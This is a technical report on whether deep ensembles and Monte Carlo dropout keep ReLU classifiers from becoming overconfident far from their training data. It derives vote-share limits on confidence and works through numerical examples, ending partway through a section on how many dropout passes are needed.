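# Do deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout stop ReLU networks from being overconfident far from their training data?

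## The problem and the two methods

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each of K classes. The largest of these probabilities is the confidence of the prediction. Confidence should fall when an input has little in common with the training data, but it rises in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a standard component of image classifiers. When almost any input is multiplied by a large enough number, these networks assign nearly all the probability to one class. This is called asymptotic overconfidence.

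Two popular remedies for overconfidence average several predictions instead of relying on one. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same data. Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions of many versions of one network, each with some units randomly removed. People who use either method hope that the predictions will agree near the training data and disagree far from it, so that the average there spreads probability across the classes. Whether the predictions disagree depends on how each network behaves far from the data, which a theorem establishes for ReLU networks.

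### Flat pieces

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit fₖ(x). The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The probabilities pₖ depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the size of the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives about 0.99995. A network's confidence far from its training data therefore depends on how large its logit gaps are there.

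A ReLU computes max(0, t), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden unit is therefore either on or off at any given input. When the pattern of on and off units is fixed, every layer is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and a chain of affine maps is also affine. Each unit's state then corresponds to one linear inequality on the input, so the inputs that share a pattern fill an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit. This intersection is a polytope, a convex region with flat faces, and it may be unbounded. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so finitely many polytopes cover the whole input space, and the network is a single affine function on each of them.

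The argument also applies beyond plain fully connected networks, because convolutional and residual layers, skip connections, average and max pooling, and the leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero) all preserve the property. Units with a curved response, such as tanh, do not preserve it, so what follows does not cover them.

### The theorem and its proof

For an input x, the scaled inputs αx form a ray as α runs from 0 to infinity. On each polytope, the logits are Vx + c, where the matrix V has one row per class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that if V has no two identical rows on any polytope, then for every x outside a set of zero volume, the softmax probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as α tends to infinity.

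The first step of the proof is to show that the ray eventually stays in one polytope. Each polytope is convex, so if it contains two points of the ray, it also contains the segment between them. The ray therefore cannot leave a polytope and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many polytopes, the ray must eventually stay in one, which is the outer linear region of that ray.

Inside this region the logits are one fixed affine function. Let vₖ be the row of V for class k, and let a be the class for which vₖ·x is largest. The gap between class a and any other class j is

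fₐ(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α (vₐ − vⱼ)·x + (cₐ − cⱼ)

The constants cₐ and cⱼ are fixed, while the first term grows in proportion to α. Its slope (vₐ − vⱼ)·x is positive unless the two classes tie. When the rows vₐ and vⱼ differ, a tie requires x to lie on a hyperplane, which is the reason for the "almost".

What remains is to put the gaps into the softmax. Dividing its numerator and denominator by exp(fₐ) gives

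pₐ(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gapⱼ))

with the sum running over the other K − 1 classes. Every gap grows without limit, every exponential goes to zero, and pₐ goes to 1. It gets there quickly, because the missing probability 1 − pₐ is at most (K − 1) times exp(−smallest gap) and so shrinks exponentially in α.

Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it unless the network's output is constant. The proof needs slightly less than they assume, because two losing classes can share a row as long as the winning class's row is unique. Nobody has a training method that would enforce identical rows in every unbounded region, so violating the condition on purpose is not a practical way to avoid the result.

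A limit that matters more in practice is that the theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not strictly apply to images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues tested whether the problem still arises there. They took images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest scaling factor α at which an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 9.9 for the hundred-class CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for the house numbers of SVHN, so a network can reach extreme confidence without the input being scaled very far. When they projected the scaled noise back into the pixel range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset, still received confidence above 95%. These measurements cover only four datasets and are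 not a theorem, but they give good reason to take the problem seriously even when inputs are bounded.

### A network with two hidden units

A very small example shows all the parts at work. Let the input have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and let the network have two hidden units and two classes:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

f₁ = h₁, f₂ = 2h₂

At the input (2, 1) both logits equal 2, so the network gives each class probability 0.5. Scaling this input by α > 0 gives (2α, α), where the hidden units hold max(0, 3α − 1) and α. The first unit is off until α reaches 1/3. Beyond that point the ray stays in the region where both units are on, and f₁ − f₂ = (3α − 1) − 2α = α − 1. Class 2 therefore has the larger logit until α = 1, after which class 1 does. Tripling the input gives a gap of 2 and a confidence of 0.88, and multiplying it by 11 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

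The same network also has a region where the theorem's condition fails, because both rows of V are zero there and therefore identical. Along the ray through (−1, 0), both units are off for every positive α, so both logits are 0 and the confidence stays at 0.5. Such a dead region is easy to build with two hidden units, but in a wide network an entire layer would have to switch off.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. Engineers usually fit T on held-out data that resemble the training data. In the example the gap becomes (α − 1)/T, which still grows without limit:

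| Scale α | Logit gap | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.599 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.881 |
| 51 | 50 | 1 − 2×10⁻²² | 0.99995 |

With a temperature of 5, an input must be about five times as far away to get the same confidence, but at any finite temperature the confidence still approaches 1 as the distance grows. Rejecting low-confidence predictions works no better, because the predictions that should be rejected have high confidence.

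This overconfidence also appears in experiments. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, scaled 2,000 noise images by a factor of 2,000 and fed them to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its mean maximum confidence (MMC), which is confidence averaged over a test set, was 98.7% on the noise and 98.4% after temperature scaling. Both figures were higher than those for real test photographs, where MMC was 97.1% before temperature scaling and 95.4% after.

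### The two procedures

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the following recipe for deep ensembles in classification.

1. Fix one architecture and one training loss. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss qualifies.
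2. Draw M sets of starting weights at random. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train the M networks independently on the full training set, each with its own random shuffling of the examples.
4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their probabilities: p(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y|x).

The original deep ensemble method optionally trains on slightly perturbed copies of the examples to smooth the predictions. It does not use bagging, an older practice in which each member trains on its own random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. The members of a standard deep ensemble therefore differ only in their random seeds.

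Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training method that sets a random selection of hidden units to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off at test time and rescale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, and justified this by interpreting dropout as approximate Bayesian inference.

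1. Train one network with dropout in the usual way. An existing network that already uses dropout will serve as it is.
2. For a new input, draw a random mask that decides which units to drop, and run the network with those units at zero.
3. Repeat with fresh masks until there are T sets of probabilities, and average them.

In this report, "member" means either one separately trained network in an ensemble or the subnetwork that remains after applying one dropout mask.

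An ensemble of M networks multiplies the training, memory, storage and prediction compute of a single network by M. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, names this linear growth as the main limitation of ensembles and reports little gain beyond five members. Dropout needs only one training run and one set of weights, but each prediction takes T passes through the network. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth curves and 100 for an experiment with digits, but found that 10 already gave a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel, so the waiting time need not grow even though the total computation does. Dropout's reputation for needing little compute therefore rests on its training. At T = 100, it takes twenty times as many passes per prediction as a five-member ensemble, unless dropout is applied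 only near the output, so that the earlier layers need computing just once.

Both methods end by averaging softmax probabilities. This average is not the softmax of an affine function, so the theorem does not apply, and Hein and colleagues proved nothing about such averages. Averaging the logits instead would give a single, wider ReLU network, which is still piecewise affine, and its confidence would go to 1 along almost every ray (barring an exact cancellation of rows). Ordinary dropout with rescaled weights is also a single ReLU network. Hein and colleagues dismissed both methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, based on an earlier study of disease detection, but included neither in their own experiments.

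### Disagreement and epistemic uncertainty

Each member is itself a ReLU network, so under the theorem's condition its probabilities tend to a one-hot vector as α grows, with 1 for the class it predicts and 0 for the rest. The average therefore tends to the vote share, the fraction of members that predict each class, and can stay uncertain only if members predict different classes.

Disagreement means differences between the members' predictions on the same input. It is distinct from the uncertainty of their average. If two members both give the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), their average is also (0.5, 0.5) and they do not disagree. If one gives (0.999, 0.001) and the other (0.001, 0.999), the average is the same, but it is uncertain because two confident members disagree. Far along a ray, every member is confident, so the average can be uncertain only if the members disagree.

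In an early demonstration of disagreement among dropout members, Gal and Ghahramani trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with dropout at probability 0.5 before its last layer, and showed it a handwritten 1 in twelve steps of increasing rotation. The predicted class went from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images in the middle of the sequence, the probability of the top class varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 over the 100 passes, which a single prediction of "5" would have hidden. However, a rotated digit is still fairly close to the training data, so the experiment does not show whether predictions would still vary between masks at a hundred times the scale.

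Researchers read disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right predictor. More data can in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, so recording more tosses of a fair coin won't make the next one predictable. The distinction is partly a choice. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability may count as either kind, depending on the model class and the features the model receives.

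Disagreement between ensemble members also captures only part of a model's epistemic uncertainty. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the members share one training set, so their differences reflect only the randomness of training and not how the predictor would change with a different sample of data. To compare the two components, they retrained ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data and found that training randomness was the larger one on the tasks they tried. This helps explain why ensembles work as well as they do, but it doesn't guarantee that five networks trained from different seeds will disagree about an input that the training data doesn't constrain. If all five extend the same trend, they will agree, and the ensemble's output will not reflect the lack of data.

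### What would count as a cure

The stricter standard is confidence near 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With no data in a region, a classifier has no grounds for preferring any class there, so it should give each of ten classes 10%. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) calls 1/K the desirable limit. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, likewise take uniform confidence as the ideal far from the data. They state that a limit below 1 falls short of this ideal, since a prediction that settles at 0.95 is bounded away from certainty but still badly overconfident.

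The standard is demanding, but Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks meet it. The logits of such a network are weighted sums of Gaussian functions exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), each centred on a training point xᵢ. Far from every training point, these functions all approach zero, so the logits do too, and the softmax output approaches 1/K for each of the K classes. A ReLU network becomes overconfident because its logits instead grow with distance.

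A weaker standard is that the score only has to separate far inputs from familiar ones. This is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar input as more uncertain than a random familiar one. A random score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. With confidence as the score, the CIFAR-10 network in the scaled-noise experiment got 10.9%, and 10.0% after temperature scaling, so it was usually more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

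A method can come close to meeting the weaker standard while falling far short of the stricter one. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution over a trained network's weights and averages predictions over samples from it. With a ten-class network trained on SVHN and noise scaled by 2,000, one version had a mean confidence of 62.4% on the noise, about six times the ideal 10%. Its mean confidence on real house numbers was 90.8%, and the AUROC was 94.0%.

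Which standard matters depends on how the prediction is used. A hospital system that passes doubtful scans to a doctor needs a good ranking and a sensible threshold, and it can rank scans by confidence or by another score, such as a measure of disagreement. A system that multiplies the probability of each error by its severity needs accurate probabilities, so 62% confidence on pure noise is a failure for that use.

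## Where an ensemble's confidence settles along a ray

Far enough along a ray, an ensemble's prediction becomes a count of its members' votes. This follows in a few lines from the theorem that Hein and colleagues proved for single networks.

Take M ReLU networks that all meet the theorem's condition. Each member's exceptional inputs have zero volume, and so does the union of M such sets, so for almost every x all the members tend to one-hot predictions at once. The ensemble's probability for class k is an average of M numbers that each tend to 0 or 1, and the limit of a finite average is the average of the limits:

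p(y = k | αx) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y = k | αx) → nₖ / M

Here nₖ is the number of members whose winning class is k, so nₖ/M is the vote share of class k. The ensemble's confidence tends to the largest vote share, which equals 1 only if all members have the same winning class.

When M members vote on K classes, some class must receive at least M/K votes. Votes are whole numbers, so confidence also cannot settle below ⌈M/K⌉/M, where the brackets mean rounding up.

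| Members M | Classes K | Uniform confidence 1/K | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.182 |

An ensemble can reach the ideal of 1/K only if M is a multiple of K and the votes split exactly evenly. Adding an eleventh member to an ensemble of ten makes the ideal unreachable for a ten-class problem. With the usual five members, confidence cannot fall below 0.2, however many classes there are. *Classification of Radio Sources Through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses a much larger ensemble, averaging the probabilities of 50 fine-tuned networks, and 50 votes could in principle split evenly over ten classes.

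Disagreement among members does not guarantee an even split. If five members each picked one of ten classes independently and at random, all five would pick different classes only 30% of the time, and the largest vote share would average 0.36. Real members share their training data and architecture, which probably makes them agree more often than random voters would. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained graph networks kept agreeing on shifted inputs even as their errors grew.

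The limiting confidence depends on the direction of x but not on how far x lies from the data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, likewise notes that ensemble disagreement in general involves no comparison with the training inputs, so its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs must be tested empirically. Far from the data, the input space divides into cones, which in two dimensions look like slices of a pie. Every member has a fixed winning class within each cone, so the limiting confidence is constant there and jumps at the edges. The confidence of a five-member ensemble can settle only at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

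### Five members and three classes

Suppose that along some ray each member's logits are α times the slopes below, with no constant terms.

| Member | Slope, class 1 | Slope, class 2 | Slope, class 3 | Winning class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |

Class 1 has three of the five votes, so the ensemble's confidence tends to 0.6 as α grows. At α = 10, the members give class 1 probabilities of about 0.997, 0.946, 0.727, 0.002 and 0.0001, which average 0.53. Most of the shortfall from 0.6 comes from member 3, whose two largest slopes differ by only 0.1. How soon the average settles is determined by the member whose gap between its two largest logits grows most slowly.

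| Scale α | Average confidence of single members | Confidence after averaging probabilities | Confidence after averaging logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.998 |

Averaging the probabilities keeps the ensemble's confidence well below the near-certainty of its members, but in this example it still rises with distance, from 0.36 to 0.60. On another ray, the members might agree at 0.99 near the data and split three to two far away, and the ensemble's confidence would fall to the same 0.60. The vote share determines the confidence far from the data, but not how confidence changes along the way.

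The limit can also be very sensitive to small differences between members. If member 3's first two slopes were 0.4 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.4, the votes would split two, two and one, and confidence would settle at 0.4, the lowest value possible for five members and three classes. This swap would hardly change the average at α = 1, so an ensemble's behaviour near the data is a poor guide to its behaviour far away.

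### Averaging logits removes the cap

The last column of the table is for an ensemble that averages logits before applying the softmax. The average slopes are 0.40, 0.34 and 0.28, so class 1 leads class 2 by 0.06α. This gap grows without limit, so confidence tends to 1, as it does for a single network. Disagreement between members only slows the approach, because opposing slopes partly cancel.

At α = 10 the two kinds of average give almost the same confidence, 53% and 54%, but at α = 100 one gives 60% and the other 99.8%. Someone who tested only moderately unusual inputs could therefore conclude that the choice makes no difference. Anyone relying on an ensemble far from its data should check which quantity the code averages.

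Averaging logits is a reasonable choice for other purposes. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) compared it with averaging probabilities for image classification. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined separate audio and video networks on CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors expressing emotions. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging uncorrected probabilities gave the lowest. Averaging probabilities after fitting a temperature for each type of network came in between. This compromise recovers some of the accuracy and leaves the vote-share limit unchanged, because temperatures don't change any member's winning class.

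*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) proposes the maximum average logit as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with high values indicating familiar ones. Along the example ray this score is 0.4α, so it rises from 0.4 at α = 1 to 40 at α = 100, and the farthest input looks the most familiar. The score may still work well on ordinary photographs, where the scale of the input changes little.

Both kinds of averaging belong to a larger family. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes a power mean of order r, which raises each member's probabilities to the power r, averages them, takes the r-th root and rescales the results to sum to 1. Order 1 is the ordinary average of probabilities. As r tends to 0 the power mean becomes a geometric mean, which gives the same result as averaging logits. Putting one-hot predictions into the formula shows where confidence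 settles for any positive r:

limit for class k = nₖ^(1/r) / Σⱼ nⱼ^(1/r)

For votes of three, one and one, the limiting confidence is 0.82 at order r = 1/2, 0.60 at r = 1 and 0.46 at r = 2. A higher order gives more weight to minority votes, so it lowers confidence whenever the members disagree. No choice of order lowers confidence when they are unanimous.

### Ulmer and Cinà's theorem

The most direct published argument against these methods starts from the fact that their scores stop changing. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied what happens when a single coordinate of the input grows and the others stay the same. This is a natural model for tabular data such as medical records, where one laboratory value may be extreme and the rest normal. Their Theorem 1 covers several ReLU networks at once, whether they are ensemble members or dropout subnetworks, and four scores:

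- the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence
- the class variance, which is the variance of each class probability across members, averaged over classes
- predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction
- mutual information, which is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the members.

By the theorem, each score converges to a fixed value as the chosen coordinate grows, assuming that the matrix V of each member's affine function has no zero entries in the outer linear region where that member ends up. Every logit then depends on every coordinate, so each logit goes to plus or minus infinity as the chosen coordinate grows.

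The proof uses the chain rule to write the gradient of a class probability in terms of the softmax's sensitivity to each logit and that logit's sensitivity to the input. Within one linear region, each logit's sensitivity to the input is constant. The softmax's sensitivity tends to zero exponentially as the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows, so the whole gradient vanishes. An average of vanishing gradients also vanishes, so the argument extends to the averaged probabilities and then to the remaining scores.

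This proof has a gap when classes tie. Suppose the two logits are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, so that V has no zero entries. Increasing x₁ raises both logits equally, so their difference stays at x₂. The probabilities never saturate and still respond to changes in x₂, so the gradient does not vanish.

The conclusion still holds because the score is constant as x₁ grows, and it does not need the assumption about zero entries. Once the input stays in one region, every logit is a linear function of the growing coordinate, so the softmax always converges. The classes with the largest slope share all the probability in the limit, in proportions that depend on their constant terms. If one class has the largest slope, the member gives it a whole vote; otherwise, the member splits its vote between the tied classes. Ulmer and Cinà reach the one-hot case in a separate proposition by assuming that no two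 classes have the same entry in the relevant column of V. The vote-share limit therefore applies when a single coordinate grows as well as when the entire input is scaled.

To illustrate the theorem, Ulmer and Cinà trained small networks on the half-moons dataset, which has two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class. They used 500 training points and 250 validation points. The single network had three hidden layers of 25 units, and the dropout network had four. They then mapped each score and the size of its gradient across the plane.

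The single network had constant high confidence across large, open-ended areas, and its uncertainty was concentrated in a strip along the decision boundary. This strip of high predictive entropy was wider for the ensemble, and wider still for an anchored ensemble, a variant whose training encourages members to differ. With dropout, mutual information was lowest around the data but also stayed low in a tube extending beyond the data. The tube was smaller for the ordinary ensemble and almost absent for the anchored one.

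Vote shares explain why such a strip widens. In a two-class problem, a member's vote changes at its decision boundary, which is a straight line far from the data. If the members' boundaries leave the data at slightly different angles, the area between them is a wedge that widens with distance. The members disagree inside the wedge and are unanimous outside it, where confidence tends to 1. The wedge always covers the same range of directions, so going farther out does not increase the share of directions in which the ensemble is uncertain.

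### Why a fixed score can still work

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that methods of this kind cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because their certainty carries over from the data to regions without data. This follows from the one-hot limit for a single network, but it does not follow from Theorem 1 for several networks, because their score may settle at a high level of uncertainty. In the five-member example, confidence never exceeds 0.6 along the ray. If the ensemble gives familiar inputs a confidence of 0.95, a threshold of 0.8 separates them from every point on the ray.

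Convergence alone is not the problem, because the confidence of a radial basis function network also converges, and to the ideal value. All four scores are bounded for a given number of classes, so they would have to level off even if they showed more uncertainty with every step away from the data. The theorem does rule out using any of these scores to measure distance, because inputs at 1,000 and 10,000 times the original scale receive practically the same value.

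Ulmer and Cinà concede that detection could in theory succeed when the members are diverse, but they cite earlier experiments to argue that it often fails in practice. They also leave open how the fixed level relates to the members' diversity. For confidence, the vote share explains this relationship.

Their concession is narrower than it needs to be, because it presents diverse members as a case where the theorem's assumption fails. The five-member example shows that the assumption can hold even with diverse members. Adding 0.1 to every slope in the table removes all the zeros and changes no probability. If the input has a single coordinate, equal to 1 before scaling, the new slopes are the entries of V. The ensemble then satisfies every condition of Theorem 1, and its confidence still settles at 0.6.

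The remaining argument is an empirical claim that trained members rarely disagree enough in the places that matter. This may well be true, and Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains. But neither pictures of one toy dataset nor a theorem about convergence can show how often this happens.

### Regression ensembles behave differently

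A regression network predicts a number instead of class probabilities, so its output does not pass through a softmax. Far along a ray, the prediction of member m is sₘα + cₘ, where sₘ is its slope and cₘ a constant. The variance of the predictions across members is

Var(sₘ) α² + 2 Cov(sₘ, cₘ) α + Var(cₘ)

Unless all the slopes are equal, the first term eventually dominates, and the variance grows with the square of the distance. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this variance of the members' predicted means as the epistemic part of a regression ensemble's uncertainty.

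Suppose the class 1 slopes from the example, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, belonged to five regression networks. Their predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.30 at α = 1, 3.0 at α = 10 and 30 at α = 100. Members 1, 2 and 3 would contribute to this spread because their slopes differ. As classifiers, all three predict class 1, so the softmax makes the differences between their probabilities vanish in the limit. A plot of a regression ensemble's widening error bands is therefore weak evidence about a classifier.

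Error bars can still be too narrow even when the spread grows with distance. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which describes how a network's outermost pieces extend indefinitely, includes an example of small ReLU networks fitted to f(x) = x² between −3 and 3. A network that continued the curve's tangent from x = 3 would predict 171 at x = 30, where the true value is 900. A band of two standard deviations would cover this error only if the members' slopes had a standard deviation of at least about 13.5, more than twice the tangent's slope of 6. Because the error grows with the square of the distance and the spread grows only in proportion to it, the band eventually fails to cover the true value.

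Members can also share an error on inputs that are not far from the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested ten networks that predicted how a bumper beam deforms in a collision. On five held-out simulations, bands meant to contain 95% of the true values contained 42.2% on average. In two of those simulations, nine of the ten members agreed almost perfectly and were wrong in the same way.

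The quadratic growth also depends on the ReLU. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested ensembles that predict the properties of arrangements of atoms and found that their uncertainty sometimes levelled off or fell far outside the training data. One hypothesis in the study is that the tanh units in these networks saturate, so each network returns a constant and the members' predictions stop moving apart. The study also found plateaus in a more modern graph network.

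### From five votes to a distribution over weights

Many Bayesian methods average over a probability distribution on the network's weights θ instead of a short list of trained networks. Kristiadi and colleagues write the prediction as an integral:

p(y = k | x) = ∫ softmax(f_θ(x))ₖ p(θ) dθ

They do not require p(θ) to be a true Bayesian posterior, and the vote-share argument does not require it either. Almost every choice of weights gives a network that tends to a one-hot prediction along the ray, provided the theorem's condition holds for almost all weights and x avoids a set of zero volume. Because probabilities never exceed 1, the dominated convergence theorem allows the limit to move inside the integral. The result is

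p(y = k | αx) → the probability that a network drawn from p(θ) votes for class k

Networks with tied classes or dead regions contribute split votes if they have positive probability. A finite ensemble is the special case where p(θ) puts weight 1/M on each of M networks. For a continuous distribution, the lower limit on confidence is 1/K, because vote shares don't have to be multiples of 1/M. Estimating the integral from T sampled networks again means counting T votes, so the estimate is at least ⌈T/K⌉/T.

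With two classes and a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, the vote share has an exact formula. Far along the ray, the last hidden layer's outputs grow in proportion to some fixed vector u. A network with last-layer weights w votes for class 1 if w·u is positive. If w has mean μ and covariance Σ, then w·u is Gaussian with mean μ·u and variance uᵀΣu. Confidence therefore tends to

Φ( |μ·u| / √(uᵀΣu) )

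where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A mean one standard deviation from zero gives a confidence of 0.84, and a mean three standard deviations away gives 0.9987.

The average logit and the standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio settles at a constant. Confidence in classification depends only on this ratio, so it stops changing, whereas in regression the growing standard deviation is itself the uncertainty.

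Kristiadi and colleagues derived a similar limit using a standard approximation to the integral, which gives 0.83 instead of 0.84 at one standard deviation. They also proved an upper bound that holds in every direction:

confidence ≤ σ( ‖μ‖ / √(π/8 · λ_min(Σ)) )

Here σ is the logistic function and λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the variance in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest. The bound is always below 1, but if the Gaussian is very narrow in even one direction, the bound can be so close to 1 that it rules out almost no overconfidence. A proof that confidence stays below 1 should therefore include an estimate of how far below 1 it stays.

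The theorem covers two classes, but confidence also levels off in experiments with more. In their paper on infinite-feature networks, Kristiadi and colleagues scaled 1,000 test images from each of four datasets and classified them using a last-layer Laplace approximation. Even at large scales, confidence did not reach the uniform value on any dataset, although it came close on two. It stayed farthest from uniform on MNIST, where the uniform value is 0.1. Averaging over infinitely many networks removes the lower limit of 0.2 on a five-member ensemble's confidence, but confidence remains high wherever most of those networks predict the same class.

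## Where dropout's confidence settles along a ray

Monte Carlo dropout also averages over a distribution of networks, so its confidence tends to a vote share. The engineer sets this distribution by choosing a drop rate p, the probability that a mask removes any given unit. If dropout acts on H units, a particular mask that removes m of them has probability pᵐ(1 − p)^(H − m). With unlimited passes, confidence settles at the total probability of the masks that favour the winning class.

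A layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible dropout masks, too many to check one by one. When dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, a short calculation can replace checking each mask. Gal and Ghahramani describe this placement as the usual one in convolutional networks.

### Dropout before the last layer

Take two classes, and let the output of hidden unit i grow like αuᵢ far along the ray. Multiplying uᵢ by the difference between the unit's two outgoing weights gives its contribution cᵢ to the slope of the logit gap. Most software also divides the surviving units by 1 − p, which keeps the average output unchanged. With zᵢ = 1 for a kept unit and zᵢ = 0 for a dropped one, the slope under one mask is

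S = Σ zᵢcᵢ / (1 − p)

Each zᵢ has mean 1 − p and variance p(1 − p), and the zᵢ are independent, so

mean of S = Σ cᵢ

variance of S = p/(1 − p) · Σ cᵢ²

A sum of many independent terms is roughly Gaussian, provided that no handful of units dominates it. The vote share of the favoured class is then about

Φ( |Σ cᵢ| / √( p/(1 − p) · Σ cᵢ² ) )

The formula for a Gaussian over the last layer's weights gives the same expression if each weight's standard deviation is √(p/(1 − p)) times its size. Dropout thus keeps the ratio of standard deviation to size the same for every weight, whatever the data.

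Suppose that 60 units contribute +1 each and 40 contribute −1 each. The mean slope is 20 and Σcᵢ² is 100. At p = 0.5 the standard deviation is 10, so the mean lies two standard deviations above zero and the vote share is about 0.977. An exact count of the masks gives the same figure if ties split evenly. Lower drop rates leave almost no dissent:

| Drop rate p | Standard deviation of slope | Vote share from the formula | Chance that 50 passes all agree |
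|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.99997 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.977 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 17.3 | 0.876 | 0.001 |

The Gaussian approximation is rough this far into the tail. At p = 0.1, it puts the share of masks that yield a different class from the rest at one in a billion, while an exact count gives a few in a hundred million. Either way, such masks are too rare to appear in any practical number of passes.

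The table holds the contributions fixed, but a network trained at a different drop rate would have different weights. High drop rates also worsen the fit. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, reports a regression network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units that began to underfit at a drop rate of 0.75 and did not converge at 0.9.

The layer's width matters as much as the drop rate. With 1,000 units split in the same proportion, 600 against 400, the mean slope at p = 0.5 is 200 and the standard deviation is only 32, which puts the mean more than six standard deviations from zero. In a wide layer, different dropout masks favor different classes only where the units' contributions nearly cancel. *Deep Insights* recommends large models because they can explain the data in more ways and so seem to give larger uncertainty far from it. In a classifier with dropout before the last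 layer, however, that advice works only if the larger model also has better-balanced contributions or a higher drop rate.

With more than two classes, the formula applies to the favoured class paired with each other class. Adding up the probabilities that each other class scores higher than the favoured one gives an upper limit on the share of masks that predict a different class. If there are ten classes and each of the other nine scores higher than the favoured class on 0.1% of masks, confidence cannot settle below about 0.991, even though the ideal is 0.1.

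### How many passes are enough

A finite number of passes estimates the vote share by sampling. If the true share is s, the chance that T passes all vote for the favourite is s^T. For a share of 0.977, that chance is 0.79 with 10 passes, 0.32 with 50 and 0.10 with 100. A 95% chance of at least one dissenting vote requires 131 passes. Ten passes, which gave Gal and Ghahramani a reasonable picture of a regression curve, would usually show no disagreement here.

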